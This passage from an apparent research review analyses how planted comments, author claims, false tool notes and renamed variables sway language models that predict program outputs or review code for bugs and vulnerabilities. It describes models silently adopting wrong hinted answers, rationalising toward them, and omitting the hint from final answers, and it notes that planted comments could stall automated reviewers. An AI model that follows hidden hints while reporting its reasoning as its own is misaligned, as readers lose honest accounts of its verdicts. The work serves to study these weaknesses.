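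Writing out steps helped more against planted answers than against any other edit that the researchers tested both with and without a chain of thought. The average loss over both problem sets fell from 11.1 points to 4.6, which is less than half the loss that false comments or printed messages caused in models that used a chain of thought. This is evidence against the idea that models usually choose the hinted value first and then write steps to fit it, because steps written that way would offer little protection.

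In their conference slides, Lam and colleagues say that models "rationalize the hint" when they answer directly. Direct answers contain no reasoning, so they can't show that a model built an argument for the hint. Lam and colleagues also say that chain of thought reduces rationalization, which fits the accuracy figures better. Counting how many of the wrong answers equal the planted value would show how much of the loss comes from following the hint.

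Telling the models to ignore comments barely affected their direct answers. On LiveCodeBench programs with hints, it changed the scores of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B by less than one point. With a chain of thought, the same instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 90.0% to 94.6%, slightly above its score on clean programs, but Qwen2.5-72B recovered less than a quarter of what it had lost to the hints.

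The reasoning models split sharply:

| Model | Loss on CRUXEval | Loss on LiveCodeBench | Average tokens on LiveCodeBench, clean | Average tokens with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 10.9 | 19.6 | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 13.1 | 28.4 | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1,518 | 3,713 |

At high effort, o3-mini answered every clean LiveCodeBench question correctly, but it got 28% of them wrong when the code included a short comment giving a wrong answer. Extra effort reduced the accuracy it lost to generic false comments but increased the accuracy it lost to these hints. The 20,000-token output limit, which at least one run reached, may have caused some of the 136 failures, but it can't explain all of them. The 479 runs averaged 3,767 tokens, so at most 90 could have used 20,000.

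The model traces every clean program correctly, so it has little reason to doubt its own result, and the earlier argument that a model might sensibly trust comments doesn't apply here either. It may instead have treated the comment as the answer the person asking wanted, but this is a guess without its chains of thought.

### Where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's trace gives way

One of the appendix cases in CodeCrash shows a hint overriding a correct trace. The function finds the longest stretch of a list in which the values go up by one, down by one, up by one and so on, and returns its length. For the input [2, 3, 4, 3, 4], the longest stretch is 3, 4, 3, 4, so the function returns 4. The comment on the return line says 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked through the program as follows:

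| Starting point | What Sonnet worked out | Longest stretch so far |
|---|---|---|
| First element | 2 to 3 is a rise of one | 2 |
| First element | 3 to 4 is another rise where the function needs a fall, so the loop stops | 2 |
| Second element | 3 to 4 is a rise of one | 2 |
| Second element | 4 to 3 is a fall of one | 3 |
| Second element | 3 to 4 is a rise of one | 4 |
| Later elements | No longer stretch is possible | 4 |
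| Final line | "Final value of ans is 3" | 3 |

On the clean program, Sonnet correctly answered 4. With the hint present as a comment, it computed the same intermediate values, recorded a 4, and said that nothing later could beat it, but then reported 3 in the final line without mentioning the comment.

This is a very weak form of rationalization, if it counts at all. Sonnet stated the hinted value as if the trace had led there, without reinterpreting the loop or inventing a reason why the last comparison should fail. The written steps support 4, so the comment seems to have influenced the answer without changing them. This looks like what Zaman and Srivastava call a direct effect, and pasting the steps up to the final line under the clean program would test that.

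Sonnet's response would also pass a simple check that the last step matches the verdict, because both are 3. To find the inconsistency, a checker would have to compare the last step with the running value two lines earlier. The simple check would catch GPT-4o's silent error in the previous section, where the last step disagreed with the verdict.

One example can't rule out a copying error, because the value 3 had appeared in the trace just before the 4 and Sonnet might have copied the older number. Planting 5 instead would help separate the explanations. The running length never reaches 5 in the trace, so an answer of 5 would suggest that Sonnet followed the comment, and 3 would suggest a copying error.

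### QwQ-32B's collapse

QwQ-32B's response to a hint on another program was far longer. The function looks for three elements in which the middle one is larger than both an earlier and a later one, and returns the smallest sum of any such triple, or −1 if there is none. The list [6, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5] falls and then rises, so it contains no such triple and the function returns −1. The planted comment says 12. Lam and colleagues divided the chain of thought into six stages by hand:

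1. QwQ-32B executed both loops and correctly obtained −1.
2. It ran the second loop again to check, and obtained −1 again. It had not yet mentioned the comment.
3. It noticed the comment, began to doubt its result, and repeatedly re-executed the program. Every run gave −1.
4. It examined the meaning of the loop's condition in detail and still obtained −1.
5. It started searching for combinations of values that add up to 12. The input contains 3, 4 and 5, which do, and it tried to justify 12 as the output.
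6. It wrote "I'm confused" and then repeated "Hmm" more than 12,000 times until the run was cut off.

The whole chain exceeded 32,000 tokens, and 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench problems produced failures of this length. The longest chain on any clean problem was 9,206 tokens. In the published version, Lam and colleagues call this "Reasoning Collapse". They also counted words such as "hmm", "wait" and "perhaps" in this example and found that the running total followed a quadratic curve almost perfectly. The curve is weak evidence that the hint mattered, because a running total can only rise and the count covers one chain of thought. The order of events is better evidence, because QwQ-32B completed two calm, correct passes before it first mentioned the hint.

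The fifth stage is a much clearer case of rationalization than anything in Sonnet's answer. QwQ-32B had the right result, then searched for an argument that would produce the suggested one. Lam and colleagues interpret the collapse as a conflict between this search and the model's own trace, which it did not abandon. That account fits the first five stages, but the thousands of repetitions at the end may have a more mechanical cause, because a language model that has repeated a word many times can become increasingly likely to repeat it.

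The collapse is less harmful than quiet agreement to someone who relies on the verdict. A run that ends in thousands of "Hmm"s gives the user no answer to trust, and the user can see where the trouble began. Sonnet's answer looks normal, so a reader who skips to the last line will accept 3. Quiet errors are also probably more common. QwQ-32B lost a net five questions on LiveCodeBench, and the four collapses could account for most of that loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost a net 46 when it wrote out its steps, although nobody has counted how many of those answers matched the hint.

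The collapse does use more compute, and anyone who can add a comment to a file could use it to stall an automated reviewer. Stopping QwQ-32B after its second pass would have prevented the collapse and given the correct verdict. A model can also use more tokens on a hint without either failure. DeepSeek-R1's average reasoning on LiveCodeBench nearly tripled in length, and it lost only three correct answers.

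### When a false comment raises the score

Lam and colleagues used CRUXEval to test input prediction, in which a model must find an input that produces a given output. Generic false comments raised direct-answer accuracy for 14 of the 17 models, in contrast to their effect on output prediction.

The GPT-4o case from the previous section shows how. The function takes a text and a string of rules. The rule "@" reverses the text, "~" converts it to uppercase, and any other character deletes the last character of the text if the two match. The required output was "HI~". On the clean program, GPT-4o proposed the text "hi~" with the rules "~@". The first rule gives "HI~", but the second reverses it to "~IH", so the answer was wrong. GPT-4o had lost track of the order of operations.

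When the program contained false comments, GPT-4o wrote that "the comments indicate that most operations do not affect the final result". It therefore chose rules that would trigger none of the branches and supplied a text that already matched the required output. The answer was correct despite the false comments because the operations they described never ran on that input.

Choosing an input that avoids the difficult code is a reasonable strategy, and a good programmer might do the same. But GPT-4o accepted a false description of the function and gave that as its reason. The task could not expose this mistake because many inputs are valid, so a higher score can reflect less attention to the program's logic. The explanation at least showed the shortcut, and in this respect it was more informative than a correct answer alone.

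The average gain shrank from 2.2 points for direct answers to 0.3 with a chain of thought. The planted answer for this task is a function call that does not produce the required output. It lowered accuracy instead, by 12.6 points for direct answers and 7.9 with a chain of thought. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost about 27 points when answering directly and 26 with written steps, so the steps barely reduced its loss. To reject a suggested input, a model has to run the function forwards on it, and a model that only works backwards from the output may never do so.

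### A reporter's suggestion in a real repair

False hints also appear in real bug reports, because people who report bugs often guess at the cause or the fix. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, studied how Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 repaired bugs from public software projects. Each model attempted 100 tasks three times, and 243 of the 900 attempts failed the tests. The researchers read the failed attempts and labeled each by its earliest decisive error. They attributed 27 failures, or 11%, to distraction by hints in the bug report or by leftover "TODO" notes in the code.

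Their main example is issue 26194 in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. It concerns the ROC curve, which plots a classifier's true positives against its false positives as the threshold for a positive label falls. The curve should start at (0, 0), where the classifier labels nothing positive, so the library adds a threshold above the highest score. When the scores are probabilities, this threshold could be above 1. The reporter suggested a "potential workaround" of clipping the thresholds at 1 when no score exceeded 1.

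Gemini 3 Pro based its patch on that suggestion. When the highest score was at most 1, the patch added 1 to it and capped the result at 1. If the capped value was not above the highest score, the patch dropped the cap. The human developers ignored the suggestion and set the extra threshold to infinity, which is above every finite score.

Jiang and colleagues say the cap may stop the curve from starting at (0, 0). The patch they reproduce doesn't quite support this, because in ordinary cases its fallback keeps the extra threshold above the highest score. A more visible flaw is that the fallback produces a threshold of 2 when the highest score is exactly 1, which brings back the problem the reporter wanted to remove. When the highest score is 0.9, the threshold is 1. The patch follows the hint but doesn't set the threshold by a consistent rule.

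This example is more realistic than a planted comment but weaker as causal evidence. Nobody reran Gemini 3 Pro on the same report with the suggestion deleted, so the researchers inferred the suggestion's influence from the patch and the log of the attempt. The 27 failures may also come from only a few distinct problems. Each of the three models had exactly nine, as would happen if every model failed the same three tasks in every run. Deferring to a bug report is also more excusable than deferring to a code comment, because the model's job was to satisfy the person who wrote the report.

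### Open and silent use of a hint

A model that writes "the comment says 3, so the answer is 3" has followed the hint openly, as GPT-4o did on the input-prediction task. The verdict is wrong, but a reader can see why and disregard it. Sonnet probably followed the hint silently on the alternating list, since its verdict contains the planted value without mentioning the source. Silent following is hardest to detect when the model also changes its steps to lead to the planted value, because the steps then agree with the verdict and a reader has to trace the program independently to find the error.

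Rates of open acknowledgement come mostly from multiple-choice exam questions, not from judgements about code. Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young reused their design in March 2026 and found rates from about 40% to 90% for open-weight models, based on 10,276 answers that hints had changed. Acknowledgement also depended on the type of hint, at 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that appealed to someone's opinion.

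In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognize a hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a programmer who reads only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

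These percentages depend on how researchers count. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that for hints based on opinion, some methods agreed barely more often than chance. Code would make counting harder, because a model's line-by-line summary of a program may repeat a comment without giving it as a reason for the verdict. A rate for code should count only explanations that connect the comment to the verdict.

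A test should also include correct hints. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If models treat comments in code the same way, a test that plants only wrong answers, as CodeCrash does, will make them look more open about using hints than they are. A model could use a comment that correctly states the return value to skip tracing the code, and neither its accuracy nor its explanation would reveal that it had done so.

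## Claims about a program's author, safety or correctness

A model can check a planted return value by tracing the program. Many of the statements that accompany real code are vaguer, such as a comment that the code is correct, a commit listing a senior engineer as the author, or a scanner report with no findings. These claims don't change what the program does, but they are relevant to how much to trust it. In the experiments below, researchers add such claims and ask the model for one of two verdicts, correct or incorrect in some experiments and vulnerable or safe in others. A wrong answer of "safe" can't be matched to a particular comment the way a wrong return value can be matched to a planted one, so researchers have to compare how the claims shift verdicts on good and bad programs.

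### Shifted thresholds and worse discrimination

Suppose a model flags 80% of vulnerable programs (hits) and 30% of safe ones (false alarms). After a note names a senior engineer as the author, it flags 65% and 15%. The model now misses more vulnerabilities, but it can still tell vulnerable programs from safe ones about as well as before. Signal detection theory measures that ability with

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

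where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Before the note, *d′* is 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.37. Afterwards it is 0.39 + 1.04 = 1.42. The note has shifted the threshold, meaning the amount of suspicion the model needs before it flags a program.

If hits had fallen to 65% while false alarms stayed at 30%, *d′* would have dropped to 0.91, and the model would have become worse at discrimination. A test that uses only vulnerable programs can't separate the two cases, because hits drop by 15 points in both.

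Shifting the threshold according to the author can be sensible if senior engineers write fewer vulnerabilities, just as it can be sensible to trust comments that are usually true. But a faithful explanation would then cite the author as one of the reasons for the verdict.

### Six edits to programs under judgement

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested how six edits to a program affect models that judge whether it is correct. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 beginner-level contest problems, each with one correct and one wrong human-written submission, and removed the original comments. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 read each task and program, reasoned in writing, then answered "correct" or "incorrect". The table shows how each edit changed the share of programs the models judged correct, in percentage points, averaged over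 all models and languages.

| Edit | What it adds | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared correctness | The comment "correct code" | +17.0 | +15.5 |
| Authority | A comment crediting an expert | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Reverse authority | A comment blaming a novice | −6.7 | −4.4 |
| Misleading task | Two or three false comments about what the code does | −21.2 | −9.5 |
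| Variable change | Random 24-letter names | +1.9 | +4.9 |
| Illusory complexity | One function that nothing calls | −1.4 | +1.4 |

A comment containing the words "correct code" shifted the models' threshold for accepting a program. With the comment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate rose from 66% to 82% for correct programs and from 21% to 37% for wrong ones. Its *d′*, which measures how well it distinguished correct programs from wrong ones, went from 1.23 to 1.25, treating acceptance of a correct program as a hit. For the other five models, *d′* changed by about 0.1 or less. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the largest shift, accepting 21% of correct programs without the comment and 54% with it.

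The misleading descriptions did more damage. They made all six models more likely to reject programs and also lowered *d′* by 0.2 to 0.3 in each, for example from 1.34 to 1.03 in GPT-4o. This makes sense because a false description of a line can make a model misread it, whereas "correct code" doesn't describe any particular line. The edit may also influence models by accusing the program of errors, since the comments in the example that Moon and colleagues print use words such as "erroneously" and "incorrectly" as well as misdescribing the program.

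The authority comments serve as a control because they are in the same position as the novice comments and about as long. Their average effect was close to zero, so the presence of an extra comment can't explain the novice effect. It is odd that an expert's guarantee of the code had almost no effect on average, while the two words "correct code" had a large one. Perhaps models treat those words at the top of a file as a label from whoever supplied it, but nobody has tested this.

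Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding more did. With eight added to each Python program, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89% of correct programs, up from 80%, and 53% of wrong ones, up from 37%, while its *d′* barely changed.

The judges wrote out their reasoning in every condition and were still biased. Moon and colleagues did not test the judges without reasoning, so their results can't show whether reasoning weakened the biases.

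In one experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote test inputs with expected outputs for the Python programs, then worked through the code on those inputs without running it. With these test cases, the misleading descriptions lowered its acceptance of correct programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8. But the claim "correct code" still raised that acceptance rate by 8.1 points, compared with 8.4 without test cases. Test cases also reduced the model's accuracy on unedited programs from about 72% to 67%.

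### Flaws that the judges invented or overlooked

Moon and colleagues scored only the verdicts, but they print one judge's reasoning on two programs. The first program solves a problem in which a group of people must travel through six cities in order, using five vehicles of limited capacity. The answer is the number of trips the smallest vehicle needs, plus 4. The program computes this correctly but writes the "plus 4" as "− 1 + 5".

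The judge accepted the original program. When a comment credited the code to a novice, it objected that subtracting 1 was unnecessary and proposed a "correct formula" that added 4 instead, which gives the same result. The explanation never mentions the novice, so it fails the counterfactual test, although it may only be incomplete. The judge raised the same false objection when the edit added an unused function, which suggests that this formula was easy to misread and that either edit could change the verdict.

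The influence of the comments is easier to see with the misleading descriptions. According to one false comment, the program ignores ship departures. The judge listed nearly the same fault, that the program ignored the ship's capacity, although the code plainly includes it. The judge presented this as its own finding, without citing the comment.

The second program should count the power strips needed to turn one socket into at least a given number, but it sometimes prints 0 when the answer is 1. The judge pointed out this fault and rejected the program. After the researchers added "correct code", the judge pointed out the fault again, writing that the output was 0 "though logically it should be 1", but accepted the program. The verdict changed even though the explanation kept its main objection, so that objection could not have settled the verdict. When the variables had random names, the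 judge wrote that the program "correctly outputs 0" and no longer mentioned the fault.

The judge also accepted the faulty program after a comment was added saying an expert wrote it. Such comments had almost no effect on average, so this change in verdict may be due to chance. Moon and colleagues averaged three runs for the commercial models but did not report how often verdicts changed between runs. They also did not count how often explanations mentioned an edit.

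### Author names and earlier scan results

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* placed the claims in the request instead of the program. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reviewed 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the repaired version of each. Some requests attributed the code to a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Others stated that an automated analysis had marked it SAFE or VULNERABLE. A neutral request included neither kind of claim.

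Mistral Small 3 shows what an author's name could do:

| Stated author | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Principal security engineer | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| None | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| Junior developer | 87.6% | 88.7% |

Most of the gap comes from trust in the senior engineer, and a smaller part comes from suspicion of the junior one. Earlier scan results could have a larger effect. Llama 3.3 flagged 28% of vulnerable functions marked SAFE and 69% of those marked VULNERABLE, and its false alarm rate rose from 23% to 68%.

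Changing the wording of the task had the largest average effect, although the wording contained no claim about the program. Adding a sentence about the benefits of correctly identifying safe code lowered detection by an average of 25 points compared with the neutral request. All eight models flagged more code when the request stressed the consequences of missing a vulnerability than when it stressed those benefits.

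Across all models and kinds of context, a one-point change in hits came with a 0.994-point change in false alarms. The context shifted the threshold, which changed the number of warnings without making them more accurate.

However, the models could barely distinguish vulnerable functions from repaired ones even with the neutral request. GPT-5.2 flagged 90% of vulnerable functions and 86% of repaired ones, a *d′* of about 0.2, and Llama 4 flagged both groups at almost the same rate. The figures would have been nearly the same if context had destroyed this ability entirely. The result is therefore strong evidence that ordinary context can move the threshold for flagging code, but weak evidence that it leaves a capable reviewer's discrimination intact.

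Some models' verdicts moved in the opposite direction to the claim. GPT-5.2 flagged 94% of vulnerable functions when the security engineer was named as the author, but only 81% when a scan had already marked the code VULNERABLE. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12 vulnerable functions only under the junior developer's name and 15 only under the senior engineer's. The researchers interpret this as two opposing effects that cancel out, but chance could produce a similar split. In repeated runs on a smaller sample, the difference between the two names was not distinguishable from zero.

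The researchers argue that the models weren't using the context sensibly, because inspecting a repaired function more closely should not produce more false alarms. This rules out closer inspection as the explanation, but models that can barely tell the repaired function from the original could still be sensibly relying on an earlier scan.

GPT-5.2's explanations are better evidence of a problem. The researchers examined nine vulnerable functions that the model had called safe both when the request was neutral and when it named the junior developer as the author, but flagged when it named the security engineer. GPT-5.2 identified the real flaw in two, came close in two more and was clearly wrong in five. In one of the five, it correctly called the function vulnerable but reported a dangling pointer that did not exist, when the real flaw was that duplicate names in the input could crash the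 program.

Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the researchers did not run a matching check on functions that GPT-5.2 flagged under every author, where its reasons might have been wrong just as often. They checked whether explanations named the real flaw, not whether they mentioned the author. They also limited explanations to ten words, which left little room to mention both, so leaving out the author means less here than it would in a full chain of thought.

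### False assurances and false warnings from a tool

A label such as SAFE gives a model no specific statement to verify. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested claims that a model could check by reading the code. They wrote a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. For each risky operation in a C or C++ function, such as an array access, it lists the conditions that the function guarantees and those it does not. The models received these lists with the function and reasoned step by step towards a verdict.

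Liu and Gao then falsified some of the notes. In a false assurance, they told the model that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked. According to one such note, line 12 made sure an array index was not negative, but line 12 was only a return statement. In a false warning, they told the model that a repaired function lacked a check that it did have. They compared each kind of false note with true notes about the same operations.

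The two kinds of false note had opposite effects on the accuracy of the model deepseek-chat. With false assurances, it correctly flagged 64% of vulnerable functions, down from 75% with true notes. With false warnings, it correctly cleared 79% of repaired functions, up from 67% with true notes.

To compare the two effects, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

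asymmetry = (increase in "safe" verdicts under false assurances) − (increase in "vulnerable" verdicts under false warnings)

The asymmetry would be zero if false assurances and false warnings were equally persuasive. The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from four model configurations, so they fixed their hypothesis and analysis before testing seven new models. In those models, false assurances increased "safe" verdicts by 11 points on average, while false warnings reduced "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. The asymmetry was 16 points after rounding, with a 95% interval from 10 to 24. It was positive in every new model except kimi-k2.6, which flagged most functions regardless of the notes.

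This is closer to a loss of discrimination than to a simple threshold shift. A general change in willingness to flag code would not make models follow one kind of claim and move away from the other. A false assurance that a check exists applies only to code that lacks the check, so it reduces hits without reducing false alarms.

Some of the 11-point loss may come from a missing warning rather than the false assurance. When Liu and Gao inserted the false assurance, they also removed a true warning about the same operation. True notes about the relevant operations had raised deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions by about 6 points compared with no notes, though that gain was not statistically significant.

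Liu and Gao did examine the explanations, using a keyword rule. By this measure, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false warnings but only 28% of false assurances. The rule missed some disputes, and estimates based on two language-model annotators were 70–81% for warnings and 43–50% for assurances. When models accepted an assurance, they often restated it as a fact, with phrases such as "the static analysis notes confirm". A reader could therefore trace the verdict back to the tool, which was not possible with the judges' explanations in Moon and colleagues' examples.

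Liu and Gao suggest that a warning about a missing check leads the model to look for it, while an assurance that the check is present leads it to stop looking. Alternatively, assurances may be harder to refute, because refuting one requires showing that something is absent. To test this, they asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately from the audit. It refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false warnings, which supports the idea that the model could usually refute a false assurance but often did not check it during the audit.

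In the same test, the model also refuted 45% of true warnings, compared with 2% of true assurances. It therefore disputes false warnings partly because it tends to reject warnings in general, and partly because it checks the code successfully. Frequent disagreement with a tool is poor evidence of careful reading unless the model also accepts what the tool gets right.

Adding the results of these separate checks to the prompt gives some evidence that written objections can change verdicts but often don't. On new vulnerable functions with false assurances, listing the claims the check had refuted raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66%. The number of answers that disputed a note rose from 56 to 114 out of 141, but the number of correct verdicts rose by only 17. Some of the extra disputes accompanied verdicts that were already correct. For a second model, qwen-plus, accuracy rose by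 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

### Thornton's null result

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that comments falsely claiming an earlier security review or outside protection had no statistically significant effect on vulnerability detection. The benchmark has 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each written for the test with one known vulnerability. Eight models reviewed every program without comments and again with the false ones. Detection changed by 5 points or less in either direction.

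Individual verdicts changed more than these averages suggest. With the comments, five commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, lost 14 detections and gained 13 across 473 comparisons. Three open-weight models lost 34 and gained 40 across 300, so about a quarter of their verdicts changed while their average accuracy hardly moved. Thornton ran each condition once, so we can't tell how many verdicts would have changed on a rerun of the same condition.

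The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. If a commercial model had lost five detections and gained none, the result would still not have been statistically significant at the usual level. For Llama 3.3, 12 losses and 11 gains are compatible with anything from a gain of about 8 points to a loss of about 10. The commercial models' hit rates were also close to 100%, so a shift in their decision threshold would have had less effect. A shift that lowers a hit rate from 80% to 65% would lower one of 95% only to about 88%. Because the benchmark has no safe programs, its results can't show whether a model's threshold shifted or the model became worse at telling safe programs from unsafe ones.

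The scoring is also a source of uncertainty, because Thornton counted a vulnerability as detected if the response contained a keyword for it, such as the name of the flaw. A false comment can contain the same keyword, so a model that repeated the comment and accepted it could receive credit for a detection. In an audit, Thornton found one such case among 14 responses to more elaborate false comments. Beyond that audit, Thornton did not study the explanations or count how often they mentioned the comments.

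Three of the models also appear in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, which allows a direct comparison of detection rates:

| Model | No comment → false comment, Thornton | Neutral → marked SAFE, *Words Speak Louder Than Code* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% → 91.9% | 90.1% → 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% → 91.9% | 91.7% → 88.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% → 71.0% | 52.2% → 28.3% |

In both studies, reassurance had little effect on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the studies conflict less on these models than their conclusions suggest. Reassurance did affect another recent commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lost 12 points when a scan had supposedly marked the code SAFE.

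The two studies' results for Llama 3.3 conflict, most likely because the code differed in difficulty. On the real C and C++ functions, the model flagged 52% of vulnerable versions and 49% of repaired ones under the neutral request. It barely distinguished the two, which would make its verdicts easier for a claim to sway. Thornton's short programs contain flaws that are easier to recognize. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* supports this explanation: author names moved detection by an average of 17 points for flaws that require the reader to follow a program's state, but by 9 points for flaws with a recognizable pattern. The studies also placed the claim differently, one in a code comment and the other in the user's request. Running both kinds of claim on the same functions would separate these causes.

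Liu and Gao also cite work in which comments designed to deceive models hid vulnerabilities from them. Thornton's result, which comes from one fixed set of comments on short programs, therefore does not show that models will generally ignore false claims about safety.

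## Renamed variables and functions

Names also describe what code does, and a researcher can change that description without adding any text. The interpreter usually uses the name of a local variable or function only to look up a value, so if the researcher replaces every occurrence with the same unused name, the program behaves as before. The researcher can confirm this without running tests by checking that the syntax trees of the two versions differ only in such names.

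That makes renaming the cleanest semantics-preserving edit. A false comment or dead code can distract a model just by making the program longer, whereas renaming leaves every statement in place. Renaming can still change a program's behavior, because some programs look up variables by name at run time, some callers pass arguments by name, and a library function works only under its own name. Careful researchers therefore don't change these names.

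### One function under four kinds of name

The sortedness check from the earlier sections compares each element of a list with the one before it. Renaming changes its header and its comparison as follows:

| Names | Header | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `is_sorted(xs)` | `xs[i - 1] > xs[i]` |
| Neutral | `func1(var1)` | `var1[var2 - 1] > var1[var2]` |
| Ambiguous | `lIlI(lIll)` | `lIll[lIIl - 1] > lIll[lIIl]` |
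| Borrowed | `adrenaline(glucagon)` | `glucagon[insulin - 1] > glucagon[insulin]` |
| Misleading | `all_different(items)` | `items[i - 1] > items[i]` |

Neutral names, like those in CodeCrash's renaming edit, only remove information. Ambiguous names also make the variables hard to tell apart, so a model may fail simply because it copies the wrong one. Borrowed names come from an unrelated field or program.

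A misleading name describes a different computation from the one the code performs, so a model that follows the name can give a predictable wrong answer. The sortedness check is a poor test of this because it has only two possible outputs. A better test is a function called `compute_max` that adds up a list. It returns 7 for [1, 2, 4], so a model that answers 4 has probably followed the name.

### Summaries and outputs without the original names

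In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) applied all four schemes to two sets of Python programs. ClassEval consists of whole classes with descriptive names, while the contest solutions in LiveCodeBench mostly use variable names of one or two letters. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

In one experiment, the models summarized the programs and GPT-4o scored each summary out of 100. With the original names, all four models scored 86 to 88 on ClassEval classes. After renaming, DeepSeek V3 scored 77 and GPT-4o only 59. GPT-4o recognized one class as a game of Minesweeper with the original names, but after renaming it described updates to a grid line by line. Scores on LiveCodeBench fell by only about 3 points on average, because a standard algorithm's purpose is clear from its structure.

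Names can hold information that the rest of the code lacks, such as whether a number is a credit limit or a speed limit. A summary of the program's purpose needs that information, so the drop on ClassEval doesn't show that the models misread the code.

Output prediction doesn't need it, because the output is the same under any names. For this task Le and colleagues kept only the more complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. The models reasoned step by step and answered each question five times. Averaged over the four models, accuracy fell by the following numbers of percentage points:

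| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Ambiguous | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Borrowed | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Misleading | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The models evidently used names even when they wrote out their steps. In CodeCrash, neutral names likewise lowered the accuracy of direct answers by about 8 points on LiveCodeBench. But the largest drops came from ambiguous names, which don't suggest a wrong answer. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 80% to 56% with ambiguous names and only to 76% with misleading ones. Much of the loss may therefore come from models confusing one variable with another as they trace the code, a mistake that a faithful chain of thought would show.

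The ClassEval figures are also imprecise because they come from 37 programs, so each program accounts for 2.7 percentage points. Repeating each question reduces the noise between runs but doesn't make the sample of programs more representative.

Le and colleagues released the renamed classes as ClassEval-Obf, a benchmark that includes each class under all four renaming schemes, so evaluators can check whether a model's score depends on familiar names. The researchers present it as a more reliable measure of reasoning about execution, though a model that recognizes a class from its structure could still recall an answer.

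### Familiar names and memorized outputs

Names should not matter to a model that traces the program, but Le and colleagues argue that familiar names trigger memorized outputs. Benchmarks circulate on the internet, so a model may have seen a function together with its test case and learned the answer. If the model recalled that answer, its chain of thought would be a post-hoc explanation, even if it looked like a trace.

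To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs that produce different outputs from the originals. They removed programs with only a few possible outputs, because a match could easily be a coincidence. Then they counted how often a model gave the old output for the new input. With the original names, GPT-4o did so on 13 LiveCodeBench samples and Llama 4 Maverick on 9. Ambiguous names reduced both counts to 5, and misleading names reduced them to 2 for GPT-4o and 3 for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek V3 never repeated an old output on LiveCodeBench. On ClassEval, every count was 2 or lower.

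This is good evidence that some answers came from memory and that names helped the model recall them. But the loss of recall doesn't explain most of the lost accuracy. Misleading names suppressed recall most, yet they lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 82.9% to 82.3%, while ambiguous names lowered it to 68.7%. GPT-4o could apparently often work out answers it could no longer recall.

The paper also shows GPT-4o tracing a program correctly under both original and ambiguous names, and describes as puzzling that such stable reasoning goes with lower average accuracy. But GPT-4o got that example right. The paper counts the recalled outputs but doesn't include the chains of thought that accompanied them. Those would be more informative, because they would show whether the model invented steps leading to the old answer or traced the program correctly and then gave the old answer anyway.

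### Names borrowed from another function

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) looked for "lexical superstition", their term for a model giving names more weight than the code justifies. Their method, Face/Off, takes the names from one real function and puts them into another. Because the borrowed names fit together, they suggest a specific but wrong purpose for the code. The researchers compared these functions with versions that had the original names, similar names or neutral placeholders.

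GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 performed three main tasks: deciding whether a description matches a function, summarizing a function, and completing a partly written one. Donor names hurt performance the most in every case. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at matching descriptions fell from 88% with the original names to 80% with neutral names and 68% with donor names. In most of its errors, it rejected a correct description. It accepted 77% of correct descriptions with the original names but only 39% with donor names.

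A model might reject a description because the names contradict it, without believing that the function does what the names suggest. Shen and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the model saw both the true description and the donor's and had to choose. The table shows how often each model chose correctly:

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Donor names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
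| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

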